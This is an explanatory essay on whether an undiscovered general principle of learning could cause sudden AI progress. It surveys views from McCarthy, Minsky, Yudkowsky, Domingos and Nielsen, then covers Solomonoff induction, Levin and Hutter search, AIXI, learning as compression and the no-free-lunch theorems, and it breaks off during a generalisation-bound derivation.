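# Could an undiscovered general principle of learning cause sudden AI progress?

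## What the conjecture claims

Some researchers suspect that learning, in both animals and machines, rests on a compact principle that nobody has yet found, and that finding it would quickly make artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable. This idea, here called the conjecture, is nearly as old as the field. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave AI its name in the 1950s, remarked that building a machine as intelligent as a person could take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", and that the engineering project would have to wait for the conceptual breakthroughs. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978. An obituary in the Bend Bulletin, *McCarthy early theorist of AI coding, e-commerce* (2011), gives the figures as 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of a Manhattan Project. The figures were presumably a joke,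 but McCarthy was serious that the breakthroughs had to come before the engineering.

McCarthy himself wavered. At a conference in Austin in 1984, he told the journalist George Johnson that AI might lack only "one Einstein", and that somebody could have the brilliant idea any day. But he thought AI would more likely turn out to be a slow, difficult science like genetics (Johnson, *The State of the Art*, 1984). In the slides for a later talk, McCarthy (2004) put the arrival of human-level AI at "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years", and said that neither faster computers nor bigger neural nets would achieve it. He thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas. Bigger neural nets have since progressed much further than his answer suggested, but whether they can reach human-level AI is still disputed.

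In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) turned McCarthy's remark into a question relevant to forecasting. They asked whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as in physics, or are a collection of special-case solutions. For the second view, they cited the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, with separate tools that evolved for separate tasks.

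If simple principles suffice for intelligence, Salamon and colleagues expect human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, and so without much warning. Neuroscientists who worked out why the brain works could build a brain-inspired AI before anyone managed to copy a whole brain in software. AIs that passed the human level would be much better than people at designing further algorithms, so growth beyond that point might be rather sudden. People might also understand such a design well enough to demonstrate that it is safe. If intelligence is instead a collection of special-purpose solutions, they expect gradual development, black-box technology, heuristics copied from the brain, and systems too complicated to prove things about or control in advance.

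They lean slightly towards simplicity. Part of their case comes from evolution. If intelligence has a simple structure, evolution should be able to make a cleverer animal by adding more copies of existing brain parts, much as an engineer speeds up a parallel computer by adding more circuits of the same design. If intelligence is a collection of special tricks, no simple change will do, just as no simple edit turns the first half of the Manhattan phone book into the second. Brain size does correlate with intelligence within humans, within rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in several lineages, including cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives), parrots and primates. AI research up to 2010 gave mixed evidence, having produced both general inventions such as Bayesian networks, which represent how probable some events make others, and special tricks such as Google's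 PageRank. They conclude that all this "weakly" suggests intelligibility and a relatively abrupt takeoff, but call the evidence "extremely preliminary". That caution seems right because a larger brain could also hold more special tricks, so the correlation with size doesn't cleanly distinguish the two answers.

Developments since then have also matched some forecasts from each answer. Today's large neural networks result from short, general training procedures, which fits the physics-like answer. But they are black boxes and owe much of their growth to hardware, which Salamon and colleagues expected under the opposite answer. A simple way of learning can evidently produce something very complicated.

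### Basic terms

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data or experience into a system that predicts or acts better. An ordinary program spells out every step in advance, whereas learners, as the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos writes in his *Prologue to The Master Algorithm*, "turn data into algorithms". For a spam filter, the data are old messages, each labeled as spam or not, and the filter is the system that the learning algorithm produces.

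Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. A filter that memorised the old messages would score perfectly on them but be useless on new ones. Data alone can't make a learner generalise, because countless rules fit the old messages equally well but disagree about new ones. The learner also needs an inductive bias, which is a tendency to prefer some of those rules to others. It might prefer short rules, for instance, or rules that treat similar messages alike.

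Data efficiency and training compute are two common measures of the resources that learning requires. Data efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, so a filter that needs a hundred labelled messages is more data-efficient than an equally good one that needs a million. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

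A discontinuity is a jump above the past trend, measured by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. If the error rate of the best spam filters had been falling by one percentage point a year, and a new method suddenly cut it by eight points, the discontinuity would be about eight years. The definition matters because "sudden" is otherwise subjective. Even very fast progress involves no discontinuity if it was already that fast.

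### Four claims in one

The conjecture makes four claims: that a compact general principle of learning exists, that present systems lack it, that people or machines can find it and run it on real hardware, and that finding it would produce a jump in progress. Any one of these can be false without changing the others much, but discussions often run them together. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page about the dispute among AI safety researchers, mostly keeps them apart. It treats whether a simple core exists, whether it has already been discovered, and what shape the resulting progress would take as separate questions.

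AI could advance suddenly even if there is no general principle and the Swiss army knife is the right image. Present systems might lack one important tool without which the others are of little use, and performance might leap once somebody found it and added it. The wiki page calls such a part a "missing gear", meaning a final piece that is only a minor design tweak. An observer might well wrongly credit the sudden advance to a deep principle.

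The claim that present systems lack the principle would be false if researchers had found it long ago. The principle might be the general method of training neural networks, which adjusts them little by little to reduce their errors, and for decades only the hardware was missing. In that case, the principle exists, runs on real machines, and may even have caused a jump in progress once it was fully used, but there is nothing left to discover.

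Solomonoff induction is a real example of a general principle that exists but can't be run. Given infinite computing power and in the limit of endless data, it predicts any source at least as well as any computable rival. No present system runs it in full, and a machine that could would presumably be far beyond anything else. Salamon and colleagues note that methods of this kind fit easily into 100 lines of Python. They also describe a search procedure by Marcus Hutter that solves any problem in a given class within a factor of five of the shortest provable time bound, plus an impractically large constant. We can therefore infer very little about how easy a method is to run from how simple it is to write down.

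Even if such a principle exists, discovering it may not cause a sudden jump in progress. McCarthy's comparison with genetics illustrates this. Gregor Mendel's pea experiments uncovered compact, general rules of inheritance, but the discovery of the double helix came about a century later. A new principle of learning could likewise be real, missing from present systems and efficient to run, but still need years of tinkering before it beat methods that thousands of engineers had already tuned. Progress would then follow the old trend or speed up slightly.

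The conjecture is true only if all four claims are, so moderate confidence in each gives low confidence in the whole. As an illustration, someone who puts 70% on existence, and 70% on each further claim given that the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 24%. So even a good argument for a simple principle isn't, by itself, an argument for sudden progress.

### Describing a learner and prescribing one

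The word "principle" is also ambiguous. It can mean a descriptive law, which predicts how a learner will behave given the learner and its data, or a prescription for building a better learner than the existing ones. The conjecture needs a prescription, so a descriptive law helps it only if someone can turn the law into a design.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's error as a function of, say, its training compute. It may closely predict the error of the next, larger training run, but it doesn't show engineers how to get lower error with the same compute. Backpropagation, by contrast, is a method for working out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust the connection. Engineers used it with great success even though they had no law that predicted how well the finished network would perform. McCarthy allowed for this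 in his 2004 slides, writing that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without anyone gaining an understanding from it.

Knowing a general principle is different from knowing how to build something that uses it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) observes in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that knowing a bicycle is made of atoms doesn't tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them. Comparisons with physics tend to overlook this difference, because Newton's theory of gravitation had to explain how comets move, not how to build one. McCarthy's joke is more careful than most later versions of the comparison, since it includes three-tenths of a Manhattan Project after the physicists have finished.

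Recent proposals for laws of learning are mostly descriptive. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues for a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory that would closely predict the training and performance of neural networks, partly through simple laws for their large-scale behaviour. The programme aims to describe networks, but its proponents hope that the mature theory will also have broad effects on engineering practice. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) goes further and holds that all forms of intelligence, from primitive life to modern science, share a common set of principles and mechanisms. *The Semantic Least-Energy Principle* (2026) proposes a single variational law for intelligence, under which a system settles wherever some quantity is smallest. One of its predictions is that very different learning systems will all tend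 towards more efficient ways of organising meaning. Confirming this would be a discovery about existing learners, and someone would still have to invent a better one.

### One principle or many

Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with McCarthy, took the opposite view from the Einstein remark. "The trick is that there is no trick", he wrote in *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of *The Society of Mind*. Minsky thought that the power of a mind comes from its diversity. People learn many ways to reach each kind of goal, inherit machinery from fish and reptiles, draw on methods that millions of ancestors developed, and have "censors" that record how imperfect methods fail. When one method fails, they can switch to another. He later argued that anatomy supports this view, because the brain has hundreds of regions with significantly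 different architectures, many of them involved in different mental activities.

Minsky's account is a strong description of what an adult mind contains, but a weaker argument about how the mind acquired it. A single learning procedure could in principle produce a great variety of methods, and Minsky himself says that each person develops many of them individually.

In his early paper, Yudkowsky argues more directly against the search for a single principle. He writes that intelligence "is not the complex expression of a simple principle", but of a complex set of them. He compares the mind's subsystems to organs, since a body without a heart stops working rather than becoming less efficient. He calls the hope for one unifying discovery "physics envy" and blames it for much of AI's history of overpromising. He argues that researchers wasted useful parts of each new approach because they treated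 it as a theory to confirm or discard. His example is EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb, and whose design later projects barely reused.

Yudkowsky's evidence from failed single-idea projects stops in 2002, before the main successes of neural networks. He also doesn't fit the pairing that Salamon and colleagues proposed, because he could deny the single principle and still take very rapid growth seriously. Part of the same paper discusses the advantages that AI could have over evolved minds, especially in recursive self-improvement, where an AI improves its own design.

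Domingos makes the boldest case on the other side. He sorts machine learning into five schools, each with its own general-purpose learning algorithm. Symbolists run deduction backwards, from observations to rules. Connectionists use backpropagation, evolutionaries breed programs by variation and selection, Bayesians update probabilities, and analogizers use support vector machines to extrapolate from similar cases. Each method works well for some problems and poorly for others. He thinks a single algorithm with the key features of all five, which he calls the Master Algorithm, could derive all knowledge, past, present and future, from data. He compares it to the Standard Model of particle physics, although the Standard Model is a description rather than something one can run.

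Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book for SIAM News in *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (2015). He found the arguments for the hypothesis incoherent because they use "single", "universal" and even "algorithm" in different senses. For example, Domingos appeals to the uniform structure of the brain's cortex, but elsewhere considers a Master Algorithm that lets several very different algorithms vote. Davis points out that a uniform cortex is, if anything, evidence against that design. Domingos also appeals to the NP-complete problems, a large family of hard computational problems that can all be translated into one another. Davis answers that computer scientists still use probably tens of thousands of different algorithms on them, depending on the details of the case. This objection is hard to answer, because showing that many problems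 share a form doesn't show that one method solves them all well. Domingos has continued to pursue unification. His *Tensor Logic* (2025) proposes a programming language with a single construct, the tensor equation, that expresses neural, symbolic and statistical AI, though this is a more modest goal than finding one algorithm for all learning.

The physicist Michael Nielsen takes a middle position in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, the appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He isn't persuaded by Minsky's argument from brain anatomy, since different brain regions might arise from common principles, much as the motions of comets and planets both arise from gravity. But he doubts that anyone will find a really short program for AI, meaning one of up to about a thousand lines of code. This limit is ambiguous, because the program that trains a network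 can be far shorter than a full description of the trained network. He still recommends that researchers act as if a very simple algorithm exists, because optimists try things and discover more than pessimists do, even when the pessimists are right.

That is advice about how to do research, not evidence that the algorithm exists. Nielsen's forecast is closer to a remark he quotes from the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who told a panel of AI enthusiasts and sceptics that some of the developments they were discussing might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen expects the key to AI to be many simple, powerful ideas. The more ideas it takes, the smaller the share of the progress that any one discovery is likely to provide.

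## Universal induction: a general learning rule that cannot be computed

The best evidence for a compact, general principle of learning is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method that no real computer can run. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964 as a rule for predicting any sequence of symbols that a computer program could generate.

### How the rule works

Suppose a learner sees a string of 0s and 1s and must predict the next symbol. Solomonoff's rule treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the string and keeps only those whose output begins with the symbols seen so far. It gives each remaining program of n bits a weight of 2^-n, so every extra bit halves the weight. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is the share of the remaining programs' total weight held by those that print a 1 next.

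For example, suppose the string so far is 01010101, and that a 10-bit program prints alternating symbols forever while a 16-bit program prints the same eight symbols and then only 1s. Both fit the data, and their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/65,536, a ratio of 64 to 1. If these were the only two programs, the next symbol would be 0 with a probability of 64/65, or about 98.5%. A 1 would rule out the alternating program and leave only the longer one. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any string, but the long ones have so little weight that the short ones usually dominate.

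In symbols, the total weight of the programs that fit a string x is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the reference machine, the computer or programming language that runs the programs. ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and the asterisk means the output may continue after x. The probability that the symbol a comes next is M(xa)/M(x). If coin flips choose each bit of the program, M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x, because n flips produce any given n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

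The rule is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million alternating symbols have a low complexity because a very short program prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than that can reproduce them. The complexity of a random source, such as a biased coin, is the length of the shortest program that specifies its probabilities.

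### What the rule guarantees

Solomonoff later proved that his rule converges on the truth. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the rule gives to a 1 and the true probability, and square it. The expected total of these squared errors, over an endless sequence, is at most (ln 2)/2 times the Kolmogorov complexity of the true source. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347. A prediction that is off by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of errors that large is at most about 35,000, even if the sequence never ends. (Some authors give a limit twice as high because they add up the errors on both symbols.)

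The reason is easiest to see for a source with no randomness. Suppose the learner always guesses the symbol with more weight behind it. Each wrong guess then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, but never the true program. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, its weight is 2 to the minus 1,000. The total weight of all programs starts at no more than 1, so it can't halve more than 1,000 times without falling below the weight of the true program. The learner therefore makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, point out that the source could be a fluid simulation or a generator of films.

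This is remarkable because the learner needs no prior information about the source. Most learning theory starts from a restricted family of sources, whereas this rule covers every computable one. The limit on its errors also doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls the theorem the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

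The guarantee is weak when a learner's surroundings are complex. If their shortest description takes a billion bits, the theorem limits the total squared error only to 347 million, which is too high to limit the error on the first thousand observations. The guarantee also covers only computable sources. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that calling the rule universal therefore assumes that nature generates only computable patterns, an assumption that is hard to evaluate.

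### Why no computer can run it

To calculate the weights exactly, a computer would have to know which programs will eventually print the string. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can tell all of these from programs that are just slow. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate of M(x) towards its true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall along the way, and nobody can tell how close it is to the true value. Sterkenburg argues that anyone who uses the rule has to stop the calculation at some point, and that a computable method for deciding when to stop produces a predictor that is no longer universal.

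No computable predictor, however clever, can learn every computable sequence, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. For any such predictor, one can build a sequence by repeatedly adding whichever symbol the predictor considers no more than 50% likely to come next. The sequence is computable, since generating it only requires running the predictor and choosing against it, but the predictor never learns it. Every learner that runs on a real machine therefore fails on some problems, which the no-free-lunch theorems also show by a different argument.

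A separate problem is that predictions depend on the choice of reference machine. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other using a translator program, so the complexities of an object on two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits. This difference eventually stops mattering as data accumulates, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the limit even with terrible reference machines. On finite data, however, the difference can matter a great deal. Somebody could design a language in which "01010101 and then only 1s" takes 10 bits and plain alternation takes 16. The odds in the example would then reverse, and the same data would give a 98.5% probability that the next bit is 1.

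The formula is therefore incomplete until somebody chooses a machine, and that choice is an inductive bias. Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the rule works. The guarantee of eventual success requires only that every computable source have a weight above zero, and many ways of assigning weights meet that condition. This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a proof of Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are better. But the weights determine how fast a learner succeeds, because a source with a tiny starting weight takes more evidence to identify. The hard part for a practical learner is choosing weights that suit the actual world, and the theorem doesn't show how to do that.

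### Searching for programs in finite time

Leonid Levin, the Soviet mathematician who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, also found a way to search through programs without getting stuck on those that never stop. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each n-bit program about 2⁻ⁿ of the computing time. Whenever a program prints a candidate solution, the procedure checks it. If a 10-bit program could solve a problem in one second, Levin search would find the solution in roughly 1,000 seconds, plus the time for checking.

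*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes Levin's method as an optimal search algorithm for approximating Solomonoff induction. The method is optimal only if we ignore a slowdown that doubles with every bit of program length. For a 100-bit program, the slowdown is a factor of about 10^30, and most useful programs are far longer.

Marcus Hutter's "fastest and shortest algorithm", published in 2002, avoids this multiplication. It spends part of its time listing the proofs of a formal system to find any that show that a program solves the given problem within a stated time. Meanwhile, it runs the program with the best proven time limit found so far. This gives the guarantee mentioned earlier, with its factor of five and very large constant.

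The constant comes from the search through proofs. It is the same for small and large instances of a problem, so it becomes negligible on large enough instances. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the constant may be negligible only on instances larger than any that people will ever need to solve.

### Approximations that run

Hutter also turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent called AIXI. AIXI uses the weighted mixture of programs to predict how the environment will respond to each possible course of action, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is also uncomputable, but around 2010 Joel Veness and colleagues built a version that runs, Monte Carlo AIXI. They replaced the mixture of all programs with a mixture of simple predictors based on recent events, and exhaustive planning with random samples of possible futures.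 The agent showed impressive generality by learning tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a cut-down Pac-Man without being given the rules, though these are tiny problems.

A newer approach is to do most of the computation during training. Grau-Moya and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, generated random programs in a small language with seven instructions. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and trained neural networks to predict its output of at most 256 symbols. Shorter programs come up more often in a random sample, so a network that predicted the outputs perfectly would reproduce a time-limited version of Solomonoff's mixture. It would not need to search through programs when making a prediction.

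They first tested the method on a simpler class of sources, in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of preceding ones. A known algorithm called Context Tree Weighting calculates the best possible predictions for these sources. After training on such sequences, the largest Transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) and the largest LSTMs (an older kind) matched the algorithm almost exactly. On the outputs of random programs, for which nobody can compute the ideal predictions, every network did better than a loose benchmark calculated from the programs themselves.

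Results were weaker beyond the training data. Training Transformers only on random programs slightly improved their accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers also failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, where LSTMs did better. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the cause may be how Transformers represent positions in a sequence. Context Tree Weighting, by contrast, works at any length. A network can therefore match an ideal predictor closely on familiar data without having learned a procedure that also works on unfamiliar data.

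Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much error this kind of imperfection can add. If a predictor's total loss, averaged over all sources according to their weights, is η bits worse than the ideal predictor's, its average squared error is at most about 0.7η worse. But on a single source with complexity K, the extra error can be as large as η times 2 to the power K, up to a constant factor. With η at 0.01 and K at 30, that is about ten million, while the limit on the ideal predictor's error is on the order of 30.

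In an example of their construction, a predictor matches the ideal one except after a particular opening string, to which the ideal mixture gives a one-in-a-billion chance. After that opening, the predictor guesses blindly for ten million steps. This adds at most a hundredth of a bit to its average loss, because almost no sequence begins that way. But on a source that always begins that way, the predictor makes ten million blind guesses every time. The result shows that excellent average scores can't rule out such failures, though it is a worst case and doesn't show that trained networks have them. Li and Teng disclose that AI tools helped to develop and draft all the proofs, which they then checked and revised themselves.

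The same analysis suggests that developers can remedy this by giving an important but rare family of tasks a larger share of the training data. The limit on error for that family then depends on its new share rather than on how rare it was originally. To do this, someone has to know which rare tasks are important.

### Learning as compression

A good predictor is also a good compressor. Arithmetic coding can store a symbol in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave it. In the earlier example, a 0 would take about 0.02 bits and a 1 about 6 bits. Language models train by minimising this same quantity over huge amounts of text, so learning to predict the next word or word fragment is equivalent to learning to compress the text.

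Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, used this equivalence in a 2023 talk, *An Observation on Generalization*, to explain why learning from unlabelled data helps with other tasks. If compressing two data sets together gives a shorter result than compressing them separately, the saving comes from structure they share. An ideal compressor would find all of this structure, so it would use everything in the unlabelled data that could help with the other task. Sutskever suggested that large neural networks approximate such a compressor, but his argument doesn't establish how closely.

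In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues measured this directly by using models trained on text to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of the original for some of their results, as Genewein and colleagues report them. Gzip is a general-purpose compressor, FLAC is made for audio, and Chinchilla 70B is a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

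| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model's own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 48.1 |
| FLAC | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 88.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla compressed speech better than a format designed for audio, although it had trained only on text. The small Transformer more than doubled the size of images and speech. The large model evidently picks up patterns that aren't specific to language. However, the test may somewhat overstate Chinchilla's advantage over ordinary compressors, because it cut all data into 2,048-byte pieces to suit the models, and a compressor like gzip usually does better on long files.

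The last column shows a more basic problem, which is that Chinchilla takes up 140 times as much space as the text it compresses. In Solomonoff's theory, an explanation's length counts against it. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) used smaller networks to look for a better balance between model size and compression. Genewein and colleagues report that models of up to 20 million parameters beat standard compressors even when their own size was counted, but only on the kinds of data they were trained on. These models did not show Chinchilla's broad transfer, and nobody has yet established at what size it begins.

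The sender and receiver can avoid transmitting a network's parameters by starting with the same untrained network and training it in step as the data arrive. They then need to send only the short training program and the coded data. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) found that deep networks compress their training data even after accounting for their parameters, and that this step-by-step coding gave shorter descriptions than storing the finished network. So a network's size alone doesn't show that it has merely memorised its data.

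The Hutter Prize rewards whoever can compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia the most within limits on computing resources. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the leading entry is a variant of CMIX, which combines many neural networks to predict one bit at a time. The prize inspired *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor on visual reasoning puzzles.

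The computer scientist Yi Ma and his co-authors have tried to turn compression into a design rule. Their principle of parsimony holds that an intelligent system should find what is predictable in its data and represent it as compactly as possible. They measure how well a representation does this by its coding rate reduction, the difference between the number of bits needed to encode all the data together and the number needed to encode each group separately. A good representation makes this difference large, so that each group is compact but distinct from the others. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, coding rate reduction is easy to compute.

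Ma's group derived a Transformer-like network called CRATE from this principle, in which each layer carries out a step of the optimisation. On image recognition, CRATE came close to standard Transformers of similar size but did not clearly beat them. The principle helped more in 2025, when the group added a coding-rate term to DINO, a method for learning from unlabelled images. This let them remove several hand-tuned components while improving DINO's results. These gains are real but ordinary for the field, and far short of a sudden leap.

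### Whether present systems already use the principle

Genewein and colleagues make the strongest case that large models approximate Solomonoff induction. If a network trains on sequences from many different tasks and reaches the lowest possible loss, its predictions must equal a weighted mixture of those tasks, with the weights updated by the evidence seen so far. Solomonoff's rule works the same way, but it mixes all programs instead of the training tasks. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, but it adapts to a new sequence as it processes it. Code, mathematics and literature come from such varied processes that, on this view, training on them yields a rough version of universal prediction. They count today's large models among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far.

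The mathematics behind this argument is sound, but it applies to a perfectly trained network, and real networks deviate from that ideal. A learner that updates its beliefs correctly shouldn't expect its predictions to drift in a known direction when the order of the data carries no information. Fabian Falck and colleagues found systematic drifts of this kind in leading language models, as the review acknowledges. The weights also differ from Solomonoff's, because they reflect how often people write about something, not just how short a program for it would be. This is probably an advantage in practice, since people mostly want help with things that people write about.

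Sterkenburg objects to calling a network an approximation of Solomonoff induction. For any computable predictor, one can define a reference machine and limits on time and program length that make the predictor count as such an approximation, so the label fits good and bad learners equally well. He thinks researchers would learn more by asking which inductive bias a network has and what kinds of data suit it. His objection seems right about the label, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that networks match the exact optimum on sources where it can be calculated.

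Even a perfect predictor wouldn't necessarily act well. A model that learns from records of experts may treat its own actions as evidence about the world. For example, it may learn that confident answers usually come from people who know the facts, and then treat its own confident answer as evidence that the answer is correct. Genewein and colleagues discuss proposals that correct this by updating only on the results of an action, but these are still mainly theoretical.

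The review divides a network's prediction loss into loss from randomness that no learner could remove, the loss that even the universal predictor incurs while identifying the source, and the gap between that predictor and the network. Larger networks and better training have been narrowing the gap without any new principle. A discovery could narrow it faster, or could supply starting weights that suit the world better and so reduce the loss incurred in identifying the source. Solomonoff's formula provides neither improvement, so if present systems lack a principle, as Sutskever suggested in 2025, it must be more specific than universal induction.

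## What learning theorems rule out and what they leave open

The no-free-lunch theorems show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learners perform equally well on average on cases they haven't seen. David Wolpert published the theorems for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search and optimisation in 1997.

Suppose a hidden rule assigns yes or no to each of the eight three-bit strings, from 000 to 111. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees the right answers for five strings and has to guess the other three. Eight rules match the five known answers, one for each way of filling in the rest. Whatever the learner guesses, one of these rules makes all three guesses correct, three make two correct, three make one correct, and one makes none correct. If the eight rules are equally likely, the learner averages 1.5 correct answers out of three, the same as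 tossing a coin. Even if all five known answers were yes, guessing no for the rest would do as well on average as guessing yes.

No learner is best over all possible worlds. One that does better than coin-tossing on some problems must do worse by the same total amount on others. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives an extreme example. Cross-validation, a standard procedure in machine learning, tests several methods on data held back from training and picks the one that predicts best. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the method that predicts worst. The two procedures perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

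This result still allows that learning can work, and that one method can work on many tasks, because our world isn't a uniform draw from all possible worlds. Wolpert uses the uniform average only as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about our world. In his formula, a learner's expected performance is an inner product, the sum over all possible problems of how well the learner does on each problem times how likely that problem is. A learner succeeds if it is "aligned" with the problems that occur.

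All search algorithms tie only under very restrictive conditions. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that the algorithms tie on a finite set of functions if and only if every function is equally likely and shuffling the outputs of any function always gives another function in the set. Landscapes fail this test because shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps would produce noise, not another mountain range. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people care about are unlikely to pass it either. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases.

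Salamon and colleagues apply this to general intelligence, arguing that if one ability helps with many learning tasks, those tasks must share a matching "general intelligibility". Looking for a general principle of learning therefore partly means finding out what real problems have in common.

### Simplicity in data and in networks

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) proposes that real problems share a low Kolmogorov complexity. Random data, like the coin flips described earlier, almost never has this property, so a uniform draw over all data sets nearly always produces noise. Goldblum and colleagues derive a no-free-lunch theorem from this, showing that a classifier can shorten the encoding of random labels by only about as many bits as it takes to describe the classifier. A classifier much smaller than the data therefore can't do noticeably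 better than chance on random labels.

Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on a range of data sets and used the networks to compress the labels. For most data sets, the compressed labels were far smaller than a direct encoding, even after counting the size of the network.

They also deliberately tested convolutional networks on data that didn't suit them. These networks suit photographs because their design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. The researchers took tables of data, on topics such as advertising clicks and flight delays, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel for each column of the table, so neighbouring pixels had no particular connection. The networks still predicted well, and a mathematical bound based only on how far they could be compressed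 came close to their actual error rates.

Language models show a similar bias. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as i counts up from zero. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, roughly as in Solomonoff's rule. Larger versions of the model gave simple sequences more probability than smaller versions did. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random parameters, produced repetitive ten-bit strings far more often than irregular ones.

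These experiments use very small languages, with three arithmetic operations in one case and repeating patterns in the other. A bias towards repetition is useful, but it is much weaker than a bias towards short programs in general. Transformers also do a limited amount of computation on each input, and Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents the models from running many short algorithms that would generalise well. Networks evidently match the world well enough to be useful, but the match has known gaps.

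*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives practical advice based on the same idea. Engineers traditionally prevented a learner from memorising noise by restricting the rules it could express. Wilson, who also worked on the 2023 paper, recommends letting the learner express almost any rule but giving it a mild preference for simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias.

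Wilson's basic example is curve-fitting. A polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵ is flexible enough that it will often fit the noise in the data, while one with terms only up to x² can't follow complicated curves. Wilson keeps all the terms but adds a penalty that grows with the power of x, so the curve uses the higher terms only when the data require them. On training sets of 10 to 100 points, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as both alternatives, whether the true curve was simple or complicated.

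Neural networks seem to acquire such a bias without an added penalty, and larger networks seem to acquire a stronger one. Wilson reports that a trained network with more parameters can compress to a smaller size than one with fewer. He calls the reason an open question. When researchers drew random parameters until a network fit its training data, the result generalised about as well as a network trained normally. This suggests that much of the bias comes from the network's design, and that the training procedure matters mainly because random guessing would take far too long on anything large.

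### A guarantee for short rules

A simple rule that fits a lot of data is also unlikely to have done so by luck. The proof needs only two steps.

A rule's true error is the share of all cases that it gets wrong. If a single rule is chosen before anyone has looked at the data and is then tested on n independent examples, the chance that its error on those examples is lower than its true error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). This bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics.

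A learner, however, chooses its rule after seeing the data, and among countless candidates a bad rule might look good by chance. To allow for this, pick a total risk of being misled, δ, and divide it among the rules in advance. A rule that takes K bits to describe gets the share 2⁻ᴷδ. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to this share and taking logarithms gives 2nt² = K ln 2 + ln(1/δ). As long as no rule's description is the beginning of another's, the fractions 2⁻ᴷ add up to at most 1, so the chance that any rule exceeds its limit is at most δ. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, therefore, every rule satisfies

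$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

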